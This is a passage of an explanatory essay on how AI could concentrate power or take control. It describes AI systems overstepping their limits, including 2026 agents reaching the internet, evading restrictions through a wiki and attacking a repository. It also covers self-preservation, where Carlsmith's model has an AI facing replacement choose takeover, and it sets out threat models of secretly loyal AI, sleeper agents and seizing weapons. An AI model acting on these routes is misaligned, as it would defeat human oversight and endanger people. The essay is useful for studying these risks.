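The third step would be hard to settle in advance. In a constitutional crisis, the authorities may disagree about what the law requires, and a leader could give the robots false information about events. Plotters today run a large risk whenever they sound out a general, who may report them, but a leader with a powerful AI adviser might find out beforehand which systems would take part.

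Loyal AI could help a leader even if the army stayed human. A president might replace civil servants with AI systems that put presidential orders first and make only minimal legal checks. The president could then use these systems for surveillance, censorship and action against opponents, without relying on officials who might resign or talk to journalists.

Loyalty could also be secret. In this scenario, the chief executive of an AI company first replaces its researchers with AI systems that follow his or her orders, then tells them to make the next generation secretly loyal to the chief executive. That generation helps design its successor and passes the loyalty on. Eventually the armed forces buy weapons that run on these systems. The weapons pass their security tests and operate normally until the chief executive uses them to stage a coup.

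Researchers have built "sleeper agents", AI systems that hide their real aims until they can act on them. Forethought wrote in 2025 that such deception was still basic and easy to discover, and took a lot of technical work, so hiding a loyalty in a prominent system would be very difficult. Forethought expects this to become easier once AI does most AI research, because few people would be left to notice. Outside auditors might also have much weaker AI than the company they were checking. But detection could improve too, if auditors test systems on huge numbers of inputs, study their internal workings and search the training data for signs of tampering.

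Finally, a few people might have exclusive access to the most capable AI. They might not need a position in the armed forces. They could have AI design and build autonomous weapons without human workers who might alert the authorities, or hack into military robots already in service.

This depends on a large lead. Forethought cites Davidson's estimate of a 40 percent chance that better software alone would bring as much progress in the first four months after AI research is fully automated as three years did at recent rates. In that case, a project four months ahead would have an advantage like ChatGPT's over the much weaker GPT-2. Forethought also calculates that one project could control the equivalent of 5 million to 50 billion human workers by 2030 if AI used computation about as efficiently as the human brain. The top of that range is 10,000 times the bottom, so the estimate is little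 help in judging how strong such a group would be.

Companies tend to use new models internally for months before releasing them. Senior executives might demand unrestricted access, and if AI replaced most of the researchers, few other people would have access to the best systems. A government could similarly concentrate access by merging all advanced AI development into a single national project.

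A successful coup leader would usually have to keep supporters happy, and strikes or civil disobedience could still make the country ungovernable. If AI could do the work of both the supporters and the strikers, the new ruler could replace them, so automation would help a ruler keep power as well as take it. This would work only if AI could run the economy.

A coup by people could also turn into a takeover by AI. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *AI-enabled coups* points out that plotters would have to trust their AI with seizing power, and could not easily use people to control it. Forethought accepts that, after a successful coup, misaligned systems might take power from the plotters. This risk gives anyone tempted to stage a coup a selfish reason to hesitate, but only if they take misalignment seriously.

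### A company with the power of a state

Cotra considers how a private company could come to rival governments. She begins by observing that just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars, people will increasingly need AI to protect them from AI. Developers already use it to find and fix weaknesses in software before attackers exploit them. Auditors may need it to spot AI-driven fraud, and countries may need it to defend themselves against armies that use it.

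Such dependence is less worrying if several suppliers are about equally good, and Cotra notes that the leading American companies have been within a few months of one another. But in an intelligence explosion, the leader could pull so far ahead that other companies' systems would offer little protection against its own. In her example, people could defend against Anthropic's AI, Claude, only by using Claude.

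The company could use this position to sell its AI to the police and armed forces while training it to put the company's values or the chief executive's orders above the official chain of command. Cotra compares the result to a government staffed entirely by foreign double agents. Or the company could keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threaten the US military. Selling to the government would depend on officials continuing to buy the company's systems. Developing its own weapons would avoid that dependence but require factories, which are harder to hide than software.

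Private companies have had armies before. In the early nineteenth century, the East India Company's army was about twice the size of Britain's. Parliament still ended the company's rule in India by passing a law in 1858, and the company's British officers did not fight to save it. AI systems trained to serve a company might not be loyal to the country in the way those officers were.

Cotra suggests requiring AI companies to sell any model they use internally, and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. Outsiders would have to check that they complied. The sales rule would prevent a company from keeping its best AI to itself, but it conflicts with Forethought's advice on military research. Forethought does not want companies to release the most dangerous abilities to the public, and would have several government bodies oversee them instead. Cotra is also wary of trying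 to keep several companies level, because a closer race would leave them less time to make their systems safe.

A commenter called Linch thinks the government is much more likely to partly or fully nationalise AI companies. Nationalisation would stop a company from overpowering the state but make a coup by the head of state easier, because the executive could then influence what the most advanced systems are trained to do.

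### Whether force is only the last step

Forethought describes a fictional scenario that combines several of these mechanisms. In 2030, the US government puts all advanced AI development under one project, led by a Dr Nathan Reeves. He gradually replaces the researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He follows the advice of an AI that nobody else can use and has these systems build a hidden loyalty to him into every later system. The project is so far ahead that no outside organisation can detect the hidden loyalty. The armed forces adopt drones, tanks and communication networks that are secretly loyal to Reeves. When the president tries to escalate a conflict abroad, Reeves orders combat robots to surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

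The robots appear only at the end. A natural objection is that Reeves had already won by then, through his official position, his technical lead and good advice. Karnofsky's AIs likewise use money, deception and human allies long before they use weapons. On this view, force only shows who has already won, and people who concentrate on weapons will act too late.

But Reeves's position became secure only when the robots obeyed him. Before that, the president could have dismissed him, a colleague could have exposed him, and soldiers could have occupied his data centres. Wealth and talent are poor protection against a government willing to use force. Mikhail Khodorkovsky was the richest man in Russia when armed agents arrested him on his plane in 2003, and the state then broke up his oil company. An AI or an executive with every advantage except force would have to stay hidden, remain useful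 or have powerful friends.

Bribery, hacking, secret loyalties and a technical lead are all ways to gain control of the same armed forces. A government that could reliably prevent any one person or AI system from commanding enough weapons for a coup would therefore make all of these routes harder, along with others that nobody had foreseen. This safeguard would have less effect on an AI that built its own weapons, and very little on forms of disempowerment that involve no fighting.

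The objection is harder to answer when someone gains command through persuasion. Soldiers usually obey whoever they regard as the lawful government, so a politician who won an election through AI propaganda would control the armed forces without having to seize them. An AI might not need to command them at all. One possible route Steckler lists is for it to threaten or cajole political and military leaders into ordering their forces to stand down. Whoever controls the armed forces still wins in these cases, but this doesn't explain much, because they gained that control through persuasion.

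Automation would make force less dependent on persuasion. A leader with a human army has to keep the loyalty of many people, and can lose it during a crisis. A leader with automated forces might only need to deceive or pressure a few developers and officials once, before the weapons enter service. The view that armed force decides the outcome is therefore more plausible for a future in which machines do most of the fighting than it is today.

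Forethought also mentions a route that would need no weapons, though it leaves this out of its analysis and makes no claim about how plausible it is. A company with a monopoly on advanced AI might grow faster than the rest of the country until it had legally bought most of the country's resources. The government could still send in soldiers, but it might be reluctant to if the company paid most of the country's taxes and ran the systems that its army used.

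## The case that people lose control through the economy and politics

Some researchers argue that people could lose control through gradual disempowerment, without anyone trying to take it from them. This differs from a company buying up most of a country, because the company would be trying to gain power.

### From measurable goals to gradual disempowerment

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano set out an early version of this view in *What failure looks like* (2019). He doubts that catastrophe will look like a malicious system taking its creators by surprise. He starts from the premise that trial and error works well for goals that are easy to measure. An AI can test thousands of ways to persuade Bob to vote for Alice and keep the ones that work, but it cannot learn to help Bob decide whether he should vote for her in the same way, because no quick measurement would show whether it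 had succeeded.

As AI gets better at hitting targets, Christiano expects the targets to become a worse match for what people wanted. A police force that aims to reduce reported crime might suppress complaints. Investors might own more and more on paper, while their advisers trick them into believing that their money still affects the world. For a while people could choose better targets. Eventually the system would be too complicated for them to correct without AI, which would itself be pursuing something measurable. Countries that slowed down would fall behind. People might never all agree that things had gone wrong, partly because they really would be getting richer for a time.

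The second half of Christiano's essay is more violent. Training might produce systems that seek influence, because such systems would behave well in order to gain it. They would remain useful until a war or a serious cyberattack let them stop cooperating when people could no longer recover. He also imagines a quieter ending, in which military leaders issue an order and find that their automated forces ignore it, and their emergency response then fails for the same reason.

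Christiano describes what happens if developers fail to build AI that tries to do what its users want. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) largely drop that assumption and argue that people could permanently lose influence even if each AI system followed its instructions and none sought power.

### Why institutions serve people

People steer the economy, the state and culture partly through deliberate acts such as voting, striking and boycotting. Kulveit and colleagues think a less visible source of influence matters more, namely that these systems cannot run without people. A café serves its customers because they have money, and most of them have money because somebody needs their work. Governments likewise need people to pay taxes and serve as soldiers. Nobody has seen a society without this dependence, so its importance is easy to miss.

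Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and workers moved to others. AI might be able to do the new tasks too. If it did, institutions could keep functioning and growing without their success depending on people's welfare.

In the United States, payments for labour have stayed at around 60 percent of national income for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70 percent. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to shrink the human share of both. A firm whose managers check every decision may lose business to one that lets AI decide. Students and employers may stop investing in skills that AI is about to acquire, which would make people even less competitive. A fall in wages might come too late to be much of a warning. In a simple model based on work by the economists Korinek and Suh, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

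People could have comfortable incomes but make a shrinking share of economic decisions, which Kulveit and colleagues call *relative disempowerment*. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Entertainment might be almost free while housing became unaffordable. Absolute disempowerment requires much stronger assumptions, because governments would have to let it happen.

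### A state that no longer needs its taxpayers

States have often extended schooling and political rights because they needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers. In an interview with Wiblin, David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, describes liberal democracy as a historical "aberration" that arose from such needs. A government that lives mainly on income such as oil revenue, which political scientists call a *rentier state*, depends less on its citizens. AI could similarly reduce governments' dependence on their citizens.

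This example uses an invented country and made-up figures, with a constant tax rate of 30 percent. By the end, most of the country's capital consists of AI systems and the businesses they run.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Total income | 100 | 300 |
| Wages | 60 | 30 |
| Income from capital | 40 | 270 |
| Tax on wages | 18 | 9 |
| Tax on capital | 12 | 81 |
| Share of tax revenue from wages | 60% | 10% |

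The government's revenue has tripled, from 30 to 90. It could pay workers 40 a year, which is more than the 30 they lost in wages. But suppose a school programme costs 3 and raises wages by 20 percent. Before AI, it adds 12 to wages and 3.6 to tax revenue, so it pays for itself. After AI, it adds 6 to wages and only 1.8 to revenue, which doesn't cover its cost. Workers also lose leverage. If half of them went on strike for a year before AI, the government would lose at least 30 percent of its revenue, and more if machines stood idle without them. After AI, it would lose about 5 percent.

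This leaves out elections. A government that has to win votes has a reason to fund schools even at a loss. Norway has remained a democracy despite its huge oil income, but it was a stable democracy before it found oil, and it still needs its people to work. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the comparison with oil states to argue that governments should tax AI before they lose the incentive to. It claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Those two countries are better examples of relative disempowerment, because their governments spend heavily on citizens who have little say in how they are governed.

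Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to weaken people's hold over policing and law. Automated security could make a government less responsive even without an AI-enabled coup, for example by predicting and preventing protests. Politicians might rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, draft those laws and explain existing ones. Citizens might then need AI to understand the law.

### Culture without human carriers

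So far, ideas and customs have lasted only when people passed them on. Kulveit and colleagues compare the spread of culture with biological evolution. A belief can spread while harming its followers, but one that ruins whole communities tends to disappear with them. If AI systems produced, selected and repeated most cultural material, even an ideology hostile to human life could survive without human followers.

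Their early example is "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes manipulative personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Some of these, including models from other companies, adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm and became famous because people found it fascinating, so it shows that machines can preserve a cultural pattern, but not that they can spread one people dislike.

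AI also competes with people for attention and affection. It can offer patience that friends and teachers often cannot, and people who use it less may feel left out as more socializing happens through it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will first compete with other people who have AI assistants, and only later with independent AI. The paper also distinguishes disempowerment from deference. Following a chatbot's advice need not disempower people unless it leaves them with a distorted view of reality or values that are not really theirs.

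Human culture might flourish and still lose influence. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Indigenous peoples in North America, many of whom use modern tools to create and share more elaborate traditional art than before, even though their cultures remain marginal in the countries where they live.

### How the losses reinforce one another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, politics and culture can influence each other in harmful ways, as well as in helpful ones, such as voters restraining companies or governments protecting culture. The tobacco industry used its money for decades to shape laws and attitudes to smoking. A company that profits from replacing people with AI could likewise pay for lobbying and advertising, win looser rules, and use the extra profit to lobby and advertise more.

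Trying to fix one system can put more strain on another. In the invented country, workers keep 21 in wages after tax and receive 40 from the government, so about two-thirds of their income depends on a political decision. Redistribution has solved their economic problem, but it has made them dependent on a state that no longer needs them much. Giving the government more control over AI-generated media would give it more power over what citizens believe. More direct democracy would help limit that power, but it would leave the state more exposed to AI's influence on public opinion.

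It is less clear why the three systems should make each other serve people worse, since they start out serving people fairly well and could equally help each other continue to do so. Kulveit and colleagues answer that the incentive to replace people exists in all three at once. That is a reason to expect pressure in one direction, but it doesn't show that the pressure would be stronger than the resistance.

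### Economic dominance on purpose

A country or company could also use this period to pursue dominance deliberately. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI could compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade, and that whoever was ahead might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. If labour's share of income shrinks, most income will go to owners of capital and land, and others will find it harder to catch up through work.

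Very fast growth could widen the gap even if everyone followed the same path. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this with an economy whose growth rate itself keeps rising, so that its size at time t is e^(t²). If the leader is one period ahead, it is larger than the follower by a factor of

R = e^((t+1)² − t²) = e^(2t+1)

This ratio is about 20 when t = 1 and about 150 when t = 2. Under ordinary exponential growth, it would stay the same. The example shows that a small lead can become enormous without any cheating, but it assumes that the follower never copies the leader's technology or gains from trading with it.

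The leader could also secure assets that others would later need. It might buy up rare earth minerals, semiconductor materials and the best sites for power stations before anyone else saw their value. It could build vast solar farms on the high seas or in space, where ownership is legally unclear, and file patents on an unprecedented scale. It could then use its influence to write national and international rules that protected these assets.

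Most of these advantages depend on other people respecting them. A patent is worthless if courts refuse to enforce it, and it normally expires after about 20 years, though that could be a very long time during such rapid growth. A solar farm in the open ocean is safe only while navies leave it alone. Influence over regulation is therefore probably the most valuable of these advantages, since it can give owners a legal right to what they hold, which governments then defend.

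### Jobs and adoption in 2026

So far, employment figures do not show that AI is making human labour unnecessary, but they do show a much narrower decline among young workers in exposed occupations. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used American payroll records through June 2026 and found no economy-wide loss of jobs associated with AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 percent below where it would have been if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations, compared with 15 percent a year earlier. Since November 2022, employment in this age group had fallen by about 11 percent in the more exposed occupations and grown by about 10 percent in the others.

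The declines came mostly from employers hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing them. They were concentrated where AI tends to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising where AI complements workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have proved that AI caused the declines. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the trends began before generative AI was widely used, and national surveys show smaller gaps than their payroll sample.

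Counts of AI layoffs are smaller than the public debate might suggest. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). The bank also estimated that construction jobs exposed to data centres had risen 319,000 above the normal trend since 2022. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the layoff count omits hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave, and construction jobs end when the building is finished. Challenger, Gray & Christmas's separate count of AI-related cuts fell from a record 38,579 in May 2026 to 1,265 in October. Goldman still expects that AI could displace one in 11 workers, probably during a recession (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*).

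Estimates of how many businesses use AI depend heavily on how researchers count. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that 18 percent of American firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026. Weighting firms by number of employees raises this to 32 percent, because large firms use AI more. A different survey, which the Federal Reserve (2026) compares with these census figures, gives 78 percent with similar weighting. By December 2026 the census figure had reached 25 percent of workplaces. Among firms that used AI, 57 percent used it in three or fewer functions. Firms that used it in more functions were more likely to report falling employment.

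None of this measures political power. A manager who approves whatever the software recommends still counts as employed, even though AI is making the decisions. A country could also lose many jobs while its voters kept full control of the government. Stable employment is weak evidence against Kulveit and colleagues too, since in their model wages can rise before they collapse. They propose more direct measures, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes and its role in drafting law. Until someone collects such figures, the 2026 data mainly show that the economic part of the process is at an early stage, if it has begun.

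### Owners, voters and honest advisers

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's report on coups, thinks the most convincing versions of gradual disempowerment depend on misaligned AI or leave a few people with most of the power. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), he guesses that everyone losing power even though AI is aligned is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

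His economic objection is that if wages disappeared, income would still go to people, as the owners of capital, and they could have AI invest it for them. Even if AI systems earned wages, competition between cheap copies might push their pay down to the cost of running them, leaving them nothing to save. Governments could tax anything left over at more than 50 percent.

Kulveit replies in the comments that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it, and that people can formally own something without controlling it. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, but the king no longer has a large say in them or spends the money, as kings once did. *Gradual Disempowerment* cites a similar case, the English landowners who lost power to industrialists even though they started with most of the wealth. But in both cases the power went to people with ambitions of their own. Obedient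 AI systems would have no such ambitions, so the comparison holds only if someone or something other than their owners ends up directing them.

Davidson accepts that ownership is very unequal, so his argument is stronger for humanity's total share of wealth than for most people's individual shares. He suggests that the state could use taxes on AI to give everyone an investment fund and let them spend only the returns, so that their support would no longer depend on a new decision each year. In the invented country, a fund that paid workers 40 a year at a 5 percent return would need 800, or almost nine years of the government's entire revenue. The timing would be difficult because the government would have to start building the fund while it still had good reasons to care about workers.

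*How to Count AIs* (2026), which discusses a corporate form for AI agents, answers worries about disempowerment by noting that people will retain the power to elect representatives and regulate AI. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, goes further and argues that scenarios in which people lose control gradually leave out social conflict. He says they include feedback that makes things worse but none that would slow the process, such as people becoming alarmed and organising against it.

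This criticism is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance. They expect companies to lobby against it and countries that resist to fall behind. But they say little about what would happen if AI threatened the income of most voters within a few years. That would very likely cause a major political conflict, which could end with strict limits on AI or with a government using the crisis to take more power.

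Davidson's remaining objection is that if developers solved alignment, presidents and chief executives could ask a truthful AI whether they were about to lose control. They would want to know, and there are few enough leading countries and companies that they could probably coordinate. One reply is that leaders already ignore good advice and appoint people who flatter them. Companies might also find that flattering AI sells better than honest AI.

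Kulveit adds that much depends on whom a government's AI serves. If it serves the American state as an institution, he thinks officials will end up approving decisions they no longer make. If it serves the president personally, the country moves towards dictatorship. A middle option is for AI to take instructions from many officials within legal limits, roughly as civil servants do now. That would preserve human control only if the officials could still judge what they were approving, and truthful advice would greatly help them do so.

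### Permanence without force

Davidson thinks people could deal with much of the problem as it appears, because it would develop slowly. Dependence on AI would not be permanent disempowerment, as Sienicki and Sienicki define it, as long as people could still reverse it. A parliament could break up companies or change who controls their AI systems without switching the AI off, just as a government can nationalise an electricity grid without causing a blackout.

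Even without violence, several things could prevent people from regaining control. A country that took decisions back from AI might lose ground to its rivals, and its people might no longer know how to run what they had reclaimed. These obstacles could last for generations, but rivals can sign agreements and people can relearn skills, especially with AI to teach them. A change in what people want would be harder to undo. If most people came to believe that AI ought to be in charge, few would try to regain control. One commenter on Davidson's essay doubts that AI could cause this change just by producing most of the world's media, because a small share of the available computing power might be enough to make equally engaging material for the human side.

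The history of kings, which Kulveit uses to show how power can slip away, was also violent. The same commenter points out that Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and that James II was later overthrown after defying it. Later British monarchs gave up their remaining powers peacefully after seeing what had happened to those who resisted. By analogy, AI systems might have to seize a few countries violently before others surrendered peacefully, which would be much closer to an ordinary takeover.

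MacAskill and Moorhouse describe how a regime could use AI to stay in power. AI can search surveillance data for dissenters, and AI supporters can remain loyal indefinitely because their values can be copied unchanged. These methods work by making resistance hopeless, so they rely on force even if it is never used. Without them, a parliament that voted to take back control could still send the police to enforce its decision. A country that automates its police may therefore lose the ability to take back control sooner than one where AI earns most of the income but people still enforce the law.

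## The case that intelligence will not turn into power so easily

Many people who expect AI to become extremely capable still doubt that it could easily take control from humanity. They point out that power also depends on resources, official position, trust and other people's cooperation. The physicist Leo Szilard, for example, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, years before anyone achieved one. He needed Albert Einstein's fame to get President Roosevelt's attention, and the American government's money and factories to turn the idea into a bomb. Although Szilard understood the weapon as well as almost anyone, he had practically no say in how it was used. He organised a petition urging restraint in July 1945, but it did not reach President Truman before the bombing of Hiroshima.

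### Capability and permission

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the best-known version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool that people can stay in control of without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They also count electricity and the internet as normal, so the word does not mean trivial.

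Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a new AI method takes time to affect society. Somebody has to turn it into products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations and laws have to change. Each stage can only go so fast, so they expect the largest effects to take decades. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), their reply to common misunderstandings, gives the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. They think the slow pace gives people many chances to correct mistakes.

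*AGI is not a milestone* (2025) accuses writers on AI risk of confusing capability with power. Capability is a property of the system, its capacity to solve specified tasks correctly. Power is the ability to change the environment, and it depends on what people allow the system to do. According to the paper, a description of "powerful AI" by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, includes both. He says it could prove unsolved theorems and write extremely good novels, which are capabilities. He also says it could order materials and direct experiments, which it could do only if somebody let it. Likewise, an AI that knew more medicine than any doctor could not do all of a medical researcher's job unless people allowed it to experiment on patients.

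Narayanan and Kapoor deny that a high c, in Sienicki and Sienicki's notation, will raise the other inputs by itself, because people control those inputs. They also doubt that any country could get far enough ahead for a decisive strategic advantage. Hundreds of thousands of people know how to build AI, most of them in private companies, so secrets spread quickly. They argue that how well a country uses AI matters more.

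Forecasting is an important part of strategy, and Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people using simple software at forecasting events such as elections. They think this because forecasting, unlike chess, soon reaches a point where more calculation hardly helps. The blogger Scott Alexander replies that human brains did not evolve to make forecasts, so there is no reason to think people are close to the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that human ability comes mainly from tools and training, which keep improving. But even if they are right, an AI that forecast no better than its opponents could still act faster and in more places at once.

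The events of 2026 are evidence against the idea that people decide how much power an AI has. OpenAI's agents reached the open internet, although the company did not intend them to. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how agents also used an old wiki to communicate despite restrictions, and attacked a software repository to try to upload malicious code. A capable system can evidently take some access that nobody gave it. But the agents did not gain lasting control of anything, and a company can tighten its restrictions after such an incident.

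Software development is a better test of how fast people hand work over to AI. In a note about Anthropic's figures on AI research, Narayanan observes that AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, yet they still need engineers. They release software only moderately faster, and it is unclear how much users have gained. This supports his claim that benefits arrive slowly. But these companies handed coding over to AI within about a year, and the risk of losing control depends on how quickly people delegate work, even if the results are disappointing.

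Narayanan and Kapoor's position on self-improving AI has shifted somewhat. In their 2025 guide, they apply their thesis even to AI that improves itself, since many of the limits on its power lie outside the system. In his keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan defends the framework "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gives recursive self-improvement as an example. He explains why this would be different in his note on Anthropic's figures. People can stay in control without supervising every task, but they need enough points at which they can check the work. Those points could disappear if AI developed its own successors without any human involvement, so he considers this closed loop a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power a company uses.

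That concession brings him closer to Bostrom and Cotra, whose scenarios begin inside an AI company. They still differ, mainly on whether such a loop is near. Narayanan expects people to keep doing the work between tasks that is too hard to define and hand over, even if AI can do every task someone can specify.

### The people missing from the story

The journalist Timothy B. Lee argues in *Predictions of AI doom are too much like Hollywood movie plots* that takeover scenarios have fewer characters and simpler plots than real history. In the Sable story, for example, much depends on one company and one AI. A real takeover would also involve banks, regulators, rival companies, armies and other AI systems, and any of them might intervene. Lee does not reject the scenarios for sounding like science fiction, because self-driving cars and talking computers once did too.

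Lee applied this to Karnofsky's AI headquarters. Suppose an AI has a trillion dollars and can do the work of a million people online. To build a large factory, it would usually need a permit, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive. The workers would realise they were making weapons, and some would report it. On a remote Pacific island, the AI would first have to build a port and an airport, and the deliveries would attract attention. Small workshops scattered around the world might escape notice, but they could not easily make the heavy equipment needed for a global war.

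This objection is strong against a secret arsenal but weaker against a factory that makes delivery robots for paying customers, because its human managers could apply for permits openly and its workers would have nothing to report. Other people in the scenario can also help an attacker, as Cortés's allies helped him.

Lee accepts that people would be in trouble if they put AI in charge of everything and it turned against them. He would therefore keep AI away from weapons and essential infrastructure, which he thinks is a better aim than trying to prevent anyone from creating a hostile AI. People who fear automated armies would mostly welcome such a rule, but they worry that competing countries and companies will not follow it.

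### Steckler's three routes

Steckler makes the most detailed sceptical argument about armed force. For a military takeover, he says, an AI would have to want one, it would have to be able to defeat or deter armies, and people would have to be careless enough to let it. He describes three approaches, which an AI could combine:

- *Taking over existing weapons.* The AI might seize drones and other systems that armed forces had already put under its control. First, though, those forces would have to replace much of their present equipment, which people operate and which is mostly offline.
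- *Building its own weapons.* It might construct automated factories, seize existing ones or persuade people to do the manufacturing. This would take a long time, during which people would become more alert to the danger.
- *Persuading armed forces not to fight.* Even if threats or persuasion made leaders order a stand-down, their troops would still have to obey. Or the AI might control something so dangerous, such as a nuclear arsenal, that nobody dared to resist.

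Steckler argues that a superintelligence would be unlikely to turn its intelligence into power because it would have to overcome many obstacles in the same attempt, a problem he calls "compounding unlikelihood." He grants that no single obstacle is insurmountable, which is why it is easy to imagine a superintelligence overcoming any one of them.

He gives no probabilities, so the following figures are only an illustration. Suppose that a takeover requires four things: the AI wants power, armed forces give it control of enough weapons, nobody discovers its aims in time, and its attack succeeds. If each has a 50 percent chance and they are independent, the chance of all four is

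0.5^4 ≈ 0.06

or about 6 percent. If each has an 80 percent chance, the result is

0.8^4 ≈ 0.41

or about 41 percent. Somebody who considers every step likely can therefore still expect the whole sequence to fail. The calculation also shows how a moderate disagreement about each step becomes a nearly sevenfold disagreement about the total.

The usual reply is the one Yudkowsky and Soares make, that closing one route leaves others open. With three independent routes that each have a 10 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is

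1 − 0.9^3 ≈ 0.27

or about 27 percent.

Both calculations assume independence, and the steps probably have causes in common. Suppose there is an even chance that governments and companies will be careful or careless with AI. If they are careless, they are more likely to train a system with dangerous aims, give it weapons, miss the warning signs and neglect their defences. Let each of the four conditions have a 90 percent chance in the careless case and a 10 percent chance in the careful one. Each still has a 50 percent chance overall, but the chance of all four is now

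0.5 × 0.9^4 + 0.5 × 0.1^4 ≈ 0.33

or about 33 percent instead of 6.

A shared cause, such as a need for secrecy, lowers the combined figure for several routes. If the three always succeed or fail together, it falls to 10 percent. So if carelessness makes every step easier and opens every route, multiplying the steps gives a figure that is too low, while adding up the routes gives one that is too high. The steps can also work against each other. An early public scare might lead governments to take precautions that make all the later steps harder, in which case even the 6 percent would be too high.

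The result also depends on how many steps the story is divided into. If a critic splits each of the four 80 percent conditions into two and gives each part 80 percent, the total falls from 41 to 17 percent without any new evidence. It is better to estimate each step assuming that all the earlier ones have happened. An AI that controls an army, for instance, has a much higher chance of defeating its opponents than an AI picked at random. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise reject multiplying the same risk factors for every pathway, because different factors matter on different pathways. They want a separate argument for each step, and they warn that we can infer little about overall risk from blocking one pathway until we have examined the alternatives.

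### If takeover is difficult

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments, especially Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's, rely heavily on the assumption that some AI systems could take over very easily, by many different routes. If that assumption is true, even a modest goal could be dangerous. Carlsmith recalls an example of Bostrom's in which an AI has to make at least one paperclip. It takes over the world so that it can keep checking that it has really made one. Even a tiny gain in certainty is enough reason to do this if the AI is sure to win and gives up almost nothing by trying.

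Carlsmith divides the requirements for a deliberate takeover into three groups. The AI must be able to make and carry out complex plans, and must consider takeover among them. It must care about outcomes far enough in the future for a takeover to help. And its incentives must favour the attempt. He lists five factors that affect those incentives, and a simple inequality can express how they fit together. An AI that weighs them rationally will attempt a takeover if

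pS + (1 − p)F − I > B

Here p is the AI's chance of success, S is how much it values a successful takeover, and F is how much it values the result of a failed one. I is its reluctance to do what the attempt requires, such as lying or killing, and B is the value of its best peaceful alternative.

When an AI is certain to succeed and can avoid everything it is reluctant to do, it will attempt a takeover if it values success (S) even slightly more than its best peaceful alternative (B). Now suppose that it values success at 100, failure (F) at 0 and the peaceful alternative at 70, and that its reluctance to do what a takeover requires (I) subtracts 10. It will then try only if its chance of success is above 80 percent. In this case, developers could make an attempt less attractive by giving the AI more of what it wants peacefully, or by training it to be more reluctant to deceive people. This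 training would not have to be perfect. If takeover were possible only through hacking and lying, for example, a fairly crude aversion to both might be enough.

However, an AI might attempt a takeover even when success is unlikely. If it expected its developers to replace it or change its goals, it might value the peaceful alternative at only 5. With the other values unchanged, it would then attempt one whenever its chance of success was above 15 percent. An AI that overestimated its chances might also try too early. Most such attempts would fail, and people might learn from them, but a failed takeover could still kill a very large number of people.

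Carlsmith thinks the incentives of weaker systems deserve much more attention, partly because people could use those systems to improve security and safety research before stronger ones arrive. He does not conclude that the danger is small, and he is less hopeful about preventing many AIs with different aims from taking over together than about preventing a single AI from gaining an overwhelming lead.

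### Disagreements among sceptics

Some critics reject the idea of extinction by AI altogether. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls it a story that the AI industry has imposed on the public. Companies may well benefit from making their products sound powerful, but this does not show that the story is false, and not everyone who tells it has a commercial interest in it. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that September, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives".

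Other critics doubt the premises about AI's goals. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) lists gaps in the argument for existential risk, which starts from the premise that superhuman systems are likely to pursue goals. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) separates claims about the direction of AI from claims about its speed and scale. A sceptic could therefore agree that AI will automate research and transform the economy but expect both to take much longer, and so expect the obstacles mainly to provide time to prepare.

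People who doubt that AI will cause extinction can still think it is unsafe. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, distinguishes AI safety from AI doom. Grossman (2026), in *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future*, considers AI's problems widespread and growing, though he sees no "digital demon". Steckler is most concerned about poorly controlled AI in military settings. He takes the escapes of 2026 seriously but does not see them as the first stage of a war against humanity. He also expects officials to be more receptive to warnings about accidents than to stories of takeover, and thinks many of the same safeguards would help with both.

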